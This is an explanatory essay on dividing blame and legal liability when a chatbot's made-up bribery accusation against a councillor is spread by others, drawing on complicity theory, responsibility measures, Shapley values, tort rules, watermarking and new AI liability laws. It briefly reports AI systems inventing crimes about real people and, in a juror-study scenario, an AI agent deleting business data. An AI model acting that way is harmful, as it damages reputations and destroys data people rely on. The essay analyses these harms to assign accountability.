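Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, ask for less than a joint project. For Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, people who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility. A complicit person makes a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong, and can be more or less complicit. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sets out their formula:

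blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility here depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew that it was wrong. Badness is how serious the main wrong was. Contribution depends on, among other things, how essential the act was, how close it was to the harm and whether it was reversible. Shared purpose is how far the person wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal but has no blame, because the act wasn't voluntary and the teller's responsibility is therefore zero.

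A rival who reposted the accusation to ruin the councillor would score on both halves of the formula, while someone who reposted it for excitement would score only on the first. This ranking is sensible, and the formula also explains why two accounts with equal followings can deserve different amounts of blame. It doesn't produce real numbers, since nobody knows how to measure badness or shared purpose on a common scale. A review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, the 2013 book in which Lepora and Goodin developed the framework, calls it "a bit clunky" but useful for thinking a situation through.

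The formula also needs a main wrongdoer, because a complicit person contributes to someone else's wrong. The owner of the big account can be complicit in the stranger's careless post, for which the stranger is responsible as the main wrongdoer. The stranger can be complicit in the chatbot's answer only if the provider did wrong in releasing the chatbot.

### Contributions too small to notice

Most people who spread a post add very little. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment, described by the writer Julian Sanchez, in which a thousand torturers each turn a dial that causes their own victim extreme pain. In a second version, each dial slightly raises the current in all thousand machines. No victim can feel the difference any one dial makes, but together the dials cause the same agony as before. Parfit thought the second group acted no less wrongly than the first. The New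 Statesman quotes him as writing that, since no torturer in that group makes a noticeable difference, "we must appeal to what the torturers together do".

The philosopher Jeff McMahan told the magazine that this solution is disputable. It is hard to believe that a man who puts one person through agony acts no worse than a man who turns a dial whose effect nobody can feel.

An essay in The New York Times (2018) applies the story to social media. One ugly comment about someone may go unnoticed, but several hundred mocking comments and a thousand likes can crush them. The same may be true of abuse aimed at the councillor once the post is popular, because she would hardly feel one insult more or less. But each extra view of the post can matter. If someone with 20 followers shares it, up to 20 more people may believe that she took bribes, and one of them could be her neighbour. The sharer has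 made a small difference and is responsible for it under the ordinary idea that people answer for the difference they make.

Ben Eggleston objected that Parfit's argument seems to give moral weight to merely taking part in a harmful group, which conflicts with Parfit's other views. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends the view that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, without giving any weight to mere participation. If mere participation doesn't matter, the person who reposts the screenshot to expose it as false is not to blame, which seems right.

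### How close each person came to mattering

Computer scientists have tried to put a number on a person's part in an outcome. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election. If a candidate wins by six votes to five, each of the six supporters could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody elected the winner. Their solution is to count how many other things would have to change before one person's choice became decisive. The degree of responsibility is

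1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of such changes. In the 6–5 election *k* is 0, so each supporter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch sides before one more vote could matter, so each voter has degree 1/6. Somebody who didn't cause the outcome at all has degree 0.

Suppose ten accounts repost the accusation against the councillor, and one repost would have been enough to bring it to her town's attention. Any one repost would make the difference only if the other nine accounts held back, so each account's degree of responsibility is 1/10. If five reposts were needed, only five of the other nine would have to hold back, so each account's degree is 1/6. The prompt writer's degree is 1 in both cases, because without the prompt there would have been nothing to repost.

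These numbers measure how close each person came to being decisive. They aren't shares of a whole, and in the second case the ten accounts add up to 10/6 even without the prompt writer. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

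The basic measure ignores the size of each contribution, so Chockler and Halpern also propose weights. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses. They say that the porch could bear 999 pounds and that each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but with that limit neither load was enough alone, so by their own definition each person has degree 1. If either load alone would have broken the porch, the basic measure does give each person 1/2, and the weighted one gives 9/10 and 1/10. Reposts could be weighted by follower count in the same way.

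A harder problem is that the voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, although 99 others voted with the second voter. Halpern was already working on another measure, based on the Shapley value, to distinguish such cases.

### Dividing a million views

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a joint result among the people who produced it. Each person's share is the amount they add to the result when people join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining. The shares always add up to the total. In the 100–99 election, each of the 100 winning voters gets 1/100.

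Suppose the councillor post gets a million views. If any one of the prompt writer, the provider and the stranger who uploaded it were missing, it would get none. Those three alone would get it 100,000 views, and the big account adds the other 900,000 by reposting it.

Four parties can join in 24 different orders. The big account adds views only if it joins last, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its share is a quarter of 900,000, or 225,000 views. The other three are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 775,000 equally, about 258,333 each.

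| | Prompt writer | Provider | Uploader | Big account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 258,333 | 258,333 | 258,333 | 225,000 |
| Any other model would have done the same | 350,000 | 0 | 350,000 | 300,000 |
| A second big account also reposts, and either would have been enough | 303,333 | 303,333 | 303,333 | 45,000 each |

Surprisingly, the big account has the smallest share in the first row, though it brought in 90% of the audience. The formula splits those 900,000 views equally among all four parties, because each was necessary for them, and divides the first 100,000 among the other three. The arithmetic about causes is correct, but the result would be absurd as a verdict on blame, since it ranks someone who asked an innocent question above someone who told two million people "big if true".

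The shares also depend on which parties one counts. If the host is added as another necessary party, the big account's share falls to 180,000 views and everyone else's to 205,000, though nobody has behaved differently. If the provider is really two companies, one that built the model and one that runs the chatbot, their combined share is 410,000 views, which they could reduce to 258,333 by merging.

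Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejects giving each participant a fraction of the total and thinks people should look at the difference their own act makes. He would have the owner of the big account count all 900,000 extra views when deciding whether to repost, not 225,000. The other three each made a difference of a million, so the four differences add up to 3.9 million, though the post had only a million views. This is not a problem when people are deciding what to do or judging what somebody did, because two people can both be fully to blame for the same injury. Fractions are useful for dividing a fixed total, such as a bill.

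### "It would have happened anyway"

The second row of the table shows the effect of a common excuse, that any other model would also have accused the councillor. If so, the provider made no difference, and its share falls from 258,333 to zero. The accusation still gets a million views, so the other three parties' shares go up, even though they did exactly what they did before.

The excuse assumes that a rival chatbot would have invented something as damaging, which may be false. Chatbots' answers vary, and a rival might have said it didn't know why she resigned. A provider relying on the excuse ought to show how often other models did so when given the same prompt many times. If they did so one time in ten, the excuse lowers the provider's average share by only a tenth, from 258,333 views to about 232,500.

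Even if the claim is true, the same reasoning could excuse everyone. Perhaps another resident would have asked the same question, another stranger would have posted the answer, and another big account would have shared it. Then all four shares would be zero, and nobody would have caused the million views that occurred. *The Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin 2022) describes the same difficulty in the killing of Julius Caesar, assuming that one stab was enough. Caesar would still have died without Brutus, or without any other single assassin, but together they plainly killed him.

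Chockler and Halpern's measure handles this better. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. They treat Suzy's throw as the only cause but give it a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change, Billy not throwing, would have made it decisive. (A more detailed model of the throws can raise the figure to 1.) By the same reasoning, a provider with one equally careless rival has a degree of 1/2, and a provider with four has 1/5. More careless rivals lower the provider's degree but never to zero, and the rivals that nobody asked have no responsibility for this post.

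Blame shouldn't shrink even that much. A hired killer is no less guilty because a colleague would have taken the job. And if every chatbot on the market makes up crimes about real people, that is a reason to criticise the whole industry, not to excuse each company.

The excuse that the harm would have happened anyway does matter for prevention. Fixing one chatbot won't protect the councillor if users move to another that is just as bad, so a rule has to cover them all. The excuse also has some force when what would have happened anyway is not another wrong. If prosecutors had announced real charges against her the next morning, the post would have done her only about a day's harm.

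### What a causal share leaves out

The prompt writer's figure would be 258,333 views whether they had asked an innocent question or ordered a lie, as long as the post and its audience were the same. The uploader's figure is also the same for a stranger who believed the accusation and a rival who knew there was no prosecution. Chockler and Halpern say that their measure ignores a person's intentions and alternatives, and that moral questions need both. They write that President Truman was certainly a cause of the deaths at Hiroshima, but that deciding whether he acted wrongly requires considering what else he could have done.

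They account for what a person knew with a second measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the person would expect to have, given what they knew beforehand. Ten marksmen in a firing squad shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, though he doesn't know it. He has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but if each thought he had a one in ten chance of having the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. People with small accounts who share an accusation are in a similar position. The one whose post goes viral causes much more harm than the others but took the same risk.

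The measure can also account for ignorance that is a person's own fault, like that of the nurse who didn't read the label. In another of their examples, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor knew, but high based on what the medical literature and a blood pressure check would have shown. A provider that never measured how often its chatbot accuses real people of crimes is in the same position as the doctor.

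Neither measure captures who could still have stopped the harm, which was the point of the Dutch cyclists and boats. Suppose 400,000 of the million views came after the councillor had sent the host and the big account a letter from the prosecutors denying the charge. The provider and the prompt writer were as necessary for those later views as for the earlier ones, but by then only the host and the owner of the big account could do much to prevent them. Dividing all million views at once hides that change.

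## Who pays when several are at fault or the originator cannot be found?

Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than one, but total damages can't exceed the loss. American courts usually ask the jury to assign each party a percentage of the fault, with the percentages adding up to 100. These percentages differ from the causal shares that the Shapley value produces, because jurors also consider how careless each party was. The law also needs a rule for cases where one of the parties has no money or can't be found.

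### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Suppose the false bribery charge cost the councillor $100,000. A jury puts 50% of the fault on the stranger who uploaded the screenshot, 40% on the owner of the big account and 10% on the provider. The stranger used a throwaway account, and nobody can trace them. Assume for now that all three are liable to her.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The owner of the big account pays $40,000, the provider pays $10,000, and the councillor does not recover the other $50,000.

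Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole loss from any one of them, and she would probably choose the provider because it has the money. The provider can then sue the others for their shares, which lawyers call seeking contribution. It would recover $40,000 from the owner of the big account and nothing from the stranger, so it would end up paying $60,000 even though it was only 10% at fault.

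Some American courts and statutes soften this by dividing the missing share among everyone who can pay, in proportion to their fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80% because another party couldn't pay. By the same arithmetic, the provider here would pay $20,000 and the owner of the big account $80,000.

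Many states compromise by making a party liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. Nobody in this case reaches a 51% threshold, so the councillor again recovers $50,000. A 50% threshold would make the stranger liable for everything, which would not help her.

| Rule | Big account pays | Provider pays | Councillor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
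| Joint and several, with contribution | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share spread | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 51% threshold | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

If the owner of the big account were bankrupt too, she would get $10,000 under several liability or the 51% rule, but still $100,000 under joint and several liability.

The rules differ in who bears the risk that a wrongdoer disappears. Joint and several liability seems harsh when it makes a company pay $60,000 for a tenth of the fault, and it gives victims a reason to look for any rich defendant who is 1% to blame. But under several liability the loss falls on the councillor, who is not at fault.

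The result also depends on whether a jury may assign a percentage of the fault to an unidentified person. In 2000 Tennessee's Supreme Court held that Wal-Mart couldn't shift blame for a customer's fall to an unknown person, because the customer had no way to sue that person. Under such a rule the jury would divide all of the fault between the provider and the owner of the big account, so the councillor would recover everything even under several liability.

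### Where defamation law departs from this

Although the worked case treats the councillor's injury as one loss with three causes, defamation law normally treats each publication as a separate wrong. The owner of the big account would therefore owe her for the harm done among that account's readers, whatever the stranger did. People who produce a single publication together, such as a newspaper's reporter, editor and owner, are each liable for all the harm it does. Someone who starts an accusation may also owe damages for repetitions they could have foreseen, as in Victoria Beckham's case, so their damages can overlap with those owed by the people who repeat it.

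Courts are also wary of letting publishers use one another's reports as an excuse. In 1962 the House of Lords held that the *Daily Mail* could not reduce the damages it owed Philip Dingle, the town clerk of Manchester, by showing that other reports had already hurt his reputation in the same way. Otherwise every paper could have made the same argument. To prevent double compensation, English law does let a defendant show that the victim has already won damages elsewhere for similar words.

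American law departs further. Percentages of fault work best for comparing degrees of carelessness, but the councillor must prove knowledge or recklessness because she held public office. Section 230 probably also protects the stranger and the owner of the big account. If a jury could still assign them percentages, the provider would pay $10,000 and she would lose the other $90,000, even though she knows who owns the big account. An immunity can therefore leave a victim uncompensated, just as a missing wrongdoer can. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, Utah spreads the shares of immune parties over the others only if those shares total less than 40%, and here they total 90%.

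### Jurors who blame the machine

In the worked case, the chatbot bears no share because it isn't a legal person and can't pay. Jurors may want to give it one anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans recruited online. Each judged two of four invented cases, which produced 398 records. In one case, a cloned voice made a fake kidnapping convincing. In another, an AI agent deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. The others involved a harmful weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript.

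Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. Then the researchers told them that the AI couldn't legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Finally, participants learned a rule such as joint and several liability or a 51% threshold, and an on-screen calculator showed what their percentages meant in dollars.

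In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case, for a total of 97 records. When they could no longer blame it, the share assigned to the victim, the user or both rose in 71 of those records (73%). This figure assumes that the deploying company should have absorbed all of the AI's blame, so it includes records where participants merely scaled up everyone's share to total 100. Compared with simple scaling, blame moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 records (27%).

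The lower figure is more informative, because whether the company should absorb everything is the point in dispute. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded from the split, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company's share fell although the story was the same.

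Learning the legal rule made much less difference. Ten of the 258 records from participants who learned a rule with a cut-off crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only proportional rules. One person raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, enough to make it liable for everything, and explained the change with an assumption that wasn't in the story. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company liable, and propose joint and several liability for people and companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Nevada and Oregon generally prefer several liability but already make a similar exception for toxic waste.

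The evidence rules out a very large effect on jurors but not a modest one. Across all the rules, the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the line rose by 3.9 percentage points, and for the 51% rule the data are compatible with a rise of nearly 15 percentage points. Participants decided alone, without other jurors or lawyers to argue with. All four cases were accidents, and none involved publishing an accusation. The victim had usually done something careless, such as skipping backups. The councillor did nothing careless, so jurors might blame her less and the anonymous user more.

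The proposal would help her if the jury shifted blame to a user without money, because the provider would have to cover the user's share. It would not help when jurors shifted blame only to the victim, which happened in 23 records.

Another solution is to treat the AI like an employee, whose fault the law adds to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on a worker and 45% on the employer. The court added these to get 64%, which exceeded the state's 60% threshold and made the employer liable for the whole loss. If a jury gave the chatbot 45% and the provider 10%, the same method would put the provider at 55%, above a 51% threshold.

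### Finding the stranger

The councillor would rely much less on these rules if she could find the stranger. She can ask a court to order the social network to hand over what it knows. English courts have made such orders since *Norwich Pharmacal* (1973), in which the House of Lords held that even an innocent party caught up in someone else's wrongdoing can be required to identify the wrongdoer. In the United States, a victim usually sues "John Doe" and asks the court for a subpoena.

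American courts require some evidence before they order anyone to identify an anonymous speaker, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Patrick Cahill, a council member in Smyrna, Delaware, wanted an internet company to identify a person who had insulted him on a blog. The state's Supreme Court required him to produce enough evidence to reach a jury on every part of his claim that he could prove without knowing who the author was. He lost because reasonable readers would have taken the posts as opinion. The councillor should do better than Cahill, because whether prosecutors have charged someone is a matter of fact, and a letter from the prosecutors shows that the claim is false.

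A court can order a company to disclose only what it has kept. A social network may have little more than an email address and an IP address, which identifies an internet connection. The councillor then needs another order, against the internet provider, to learn who pays for that connection. By then the records may be gone. The stranger may also have hidden the connection with a VPN, used a café's wifi, or used a connection that someone else pays for, such as their mother.

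Even if she finds the stranger, she may not find the anonymous user. The provider would have a record of the user's prompt, unless the user ran the model on their own computer, as some models allow. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so the records would have been spread across those companies even if a court had ordered each one to search.

Watermarks identify the tool and not the person, so they don't solve this problem. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has chosen to comply with the EU's AI Act. A language model often has to choose between words that fit about equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words settle it instead. Anyone with the key can later test whether the words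 in a text match the choices the key would have produced.

The test needs many free choices of words to be reliable. Names, dates and other facts leave few, and a short text leaves even fewer, so the item about the councillor would be close to the worst case. Rewriting every word removes the mark. Most importantly for her, the mark contains nothing about the user or the conversation. The signed note that Anthropic attaches to image files doesn't identify anyone either.

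She could still use a watermark to find out which company to ask for records, if she had a way to check it. Each company has its own key, so one company's test can't recognise another's text. Anthropic promised a detection service in August. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI had focused mainly on marking images and audio. Byrne's *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* (2026) reported on 2 December that companies were struggling to let people check texts at all. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal underlies these methods, was disappointed that the public still had no effective tools.

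If providers put a user number in the mark, it would help some victims, but it would also let others trace people who asked a chatbot about an illness or a violent partner and shared the answer. Even marks without user numbers can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) argues that critics will use them to accuse honest writers who only had a model edit their work. It seems better for providers to keep records for a limited time and open them only under a court order, although this too fails if the stranger or the user ran the model at home.

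### Who should cover the missing half?

If the stranger is never found, someone has to bear the remaining $50,000. Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. A loss should therefore fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if someone else is more to blame.

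In the councillor's case, that party changes over time. Before anyone posts the item, the provider can train its model not to attach crimes to named people without a source, which protects anyone the chatbot might otherwise link to a crime. When the screenshot appears, the owner of the big account can check it in a few minutes. Once the councillor complains, the host and the account owner can each delete a post with almost no effort. She can do little except complain quickly.

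Reinier Kraakman, another legal scholar, wrote about people who can stop a wrong by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who won't sign false accounts. In a 1986 article on these "gatekeepers", he argued that the law should hold them liable only under certain conditions:

1. The wrong is serious, and penalties against the wrongdoers don't deter enough of them.
2. The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
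3. They can prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoers look for a way around them.
4. The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Someone who can't be traced has little to fear from the law, and a false accusation does a provider little harm unless the victim sues or the press notices. Whether the provider can prevent the harm depends on the prompt. A rival who wants a lie about the councillor can get it from a model with no filter or write it without AI, so making the provider liable would prevent few deliberate lies. But someone who innocently asks why the councillor resigned wouldn't go looking for a model that invents crimes, so a better model would have protected the councillor.

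Detection is also easier for a provider than for a host. A provider can check whether its answer has a source, as the Munich court pointed out to Google, while a host would have to find out whether a councillor took bribes.

### Strict liability, insurance and funds

The provider could be strictly liable for false accusations that its model invents. The classic argument for strict liability comes from *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), in which an exploding bottle injured a waitress. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that a manufacturer can insure against the risk, which is then "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business".

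Under strict liability, courts also don't have to decide how much care was enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in 100,000 about a named person contains a made-up crime and that each causes $2,000 of harm on average. The average harm is then two cents per answer. If an automatic check costing half a cent per answer would prevent the harm, a provider that has to pay for all of it will add the check without being told to. Under negligence, a victim would have to show that a careful company would have added it, and Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because he had no such evidence.

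However, the incentive works only if victims file claims. If only one in ten does, the provider's cost falls to a fifth of a cent per answer, and the check costs more than it saves. There is also a constitutional obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability without fault for defaming even a private person, at least on matters of public concern. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers get the same protection, but a provider would certainly argue that they do.

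Strict liability can also fall on the wrong person, such as a user who unknowingly publishes a copied passage. Cohen proposes an indemnification policy to assign fault in such cases.

A fund would pay the councillor without anyone having to decide which company should bear the loss. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance, compensates people hurt by uninsured drivers and by drivers nobody can trace. A levy on AI providers and large platforms could similarly pay for the stranger's share, with no need to identify them.

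But a fund rewards carelessness if every company pays the same rate, so the levy would have to rise with the number of false accusations a company's model makes. Somebody also has to decide whether an accusation is false, which is hard unless prosecutors have written a letter. Harm to a reputation is easier to exaggerate than a broken leg, which comes with hospital bills. And a payment doesn't correct the record, and the councillor probably wants a correction more than the money.

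### The lawful posts that would disappear

The main argument against making intermediaries pay is that they would remove lawful speech to protect themselves. This argument has shaped American law since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which the originator also could not be found. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran, who knew nothing about the posts, got many abusive calls, including death threats. AOL took the first post down, but others followed. An Oklahoma City radio station then read one out and urged its listeners to call.

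Zeran never found out who had done it, and said that AOL kept too few records to identify the person. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected AOL even after he complained. It reasoned that if notice made a service liable, the service would have to investigate every complaint or, more easily, delete whatever people complained about. His suit against the radio station also failed. Nobody paid, although the originator, the host and the amplifier had all contributed to the harm.

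To illustrate the court's worry, suppose a host earns one dollar from a post accusing a politician of corruption and would owe $100,000 if the post were false and the politician sued. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $100, so the host deletes the post. The public loses a report that is very probably true, but the host doesn't bear that loss.

There is some evidence that hosts behave this way. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom placed a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, with ten Dutch hosting companies. It then sent each a complaint from a fictitious copyright owner. Seven removed the text. The test was small and concerned copyright, and procedures have improved since. But a false copyright claim about a famous dead author is much easier to check than a denial of bribery.

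Joint and several liability gives hosts more reason to delete content, because a host that is 10% at fault can be made to pay the full $100,000 in damages. Under several liability it would owe only $10,000. A rule that is generous to victims can therefore leave readers with less content, and this trade-off is greatest when the defendant is a host.

The argument is weaker when applied to the provider. A chatbot that refuses to accuse the councillor without a source does not delete anyone's post, and a user who has evidence can still write the accusation. Voters would lose something if the chatbot also refused to discuss politicians' real criminal convictions, but the provider can avoid liability for discussing those by using court records or reliable reports. The argument is weaker still when applied to the owner of the big account, who has only one post to check.

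### What lawmakers have done so far

Most new rules on who pays for AI harm are narrower than Minnesota's no-fault law on nudification tools. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, only bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may show that someone else was at fault.

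Supporters of AB 316 wanted to settle the question of the autonomy defence before companies could spend years arguing it in court. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill, uses defamatory content as an example and acknowledges that nobody had yet tested the defence. AI companies had instead relied on the First Amendment, Section 230 and the lack of proven negligence, all of which remain available under AB 316. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text addresses most of that objection by expressly allowing evidence of foreseeability and of other people's fault.

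If Scott Shambaugh sued in California, the law would stop MJ Rathbun's operator from blaming the agent. It would help the councillor less. The provider couldn't tell a jury that the chatbot acted on its own, but it could say that nobody could have foreseen this accusation, which is nearly the same argument. It could still ask the jury to assign 50% of the fault to the stranger.

Colorado has legislated on how to divide liability, but only for discrimination. Under an act that the General Assembly passed in 2026, people can sue over decisions that an automated system materially influenced, and courts must divide fault between the system's developer and its deployer. The act covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. It creates no new joint and several liability, so if the developer goes bankrupt, the person who suffered discrimination may lose the developer's share. A developer isn't liable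 when a deployer uses the system in a way the developer neither intended nor marketed.

The act also voids contract terms that make a developer pay for a deployer's discrimination, or a deployer pay for a developer's. A similar rule for chatbots would weaken the terms of service that make users responsible for outputs, though Colorado's rule concerns contracts between businesses.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes much further than either state's law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A manufacturer's liability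 stays the same even if a third party, such as an untraceable uploader, contributed to the damage.

Several of the recitals, which explain the directive's aims, fit chatbots closely. In the text on the Council of the EU's website, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, whereas the Georgia court accepted nearly the opposite in Walters's case. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. A major update can count as a new product, so companies can't rely for long on having released a chatbot before the deadline. Platforms that merely connect buyers and sellers usually keep their exemption under the Digital Services Act. If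 nobody liable can pay, member states may use or set up compensation schemes, which could include a fund.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm: death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim didn't use professionally. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. Damage to reputation and invasion of privacy don't count, and neither does lost income unless it results from a covered harm. The councillor's $100,000 would fall outside the directive if it came from lost work. If the accusation made her clinically depressed, she could try to claim for the illness and for the income she lost because of it.

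She would still have to show that the chatbot's answer was a defect in a product. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, and in 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader of the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, ruling that its health column's wrong advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes didn't make the paper defective. A provider would say that a false sentence about the councillor is information too. She would answer that a newspaper only carries a columnist's mistake, while the chatbot's software made this one. Her answer seems right, because nobody else supplied the error, but no court has ruled on it. The directive wouldn't help Wolf River Electric in any case, since it compensates people and not companies.
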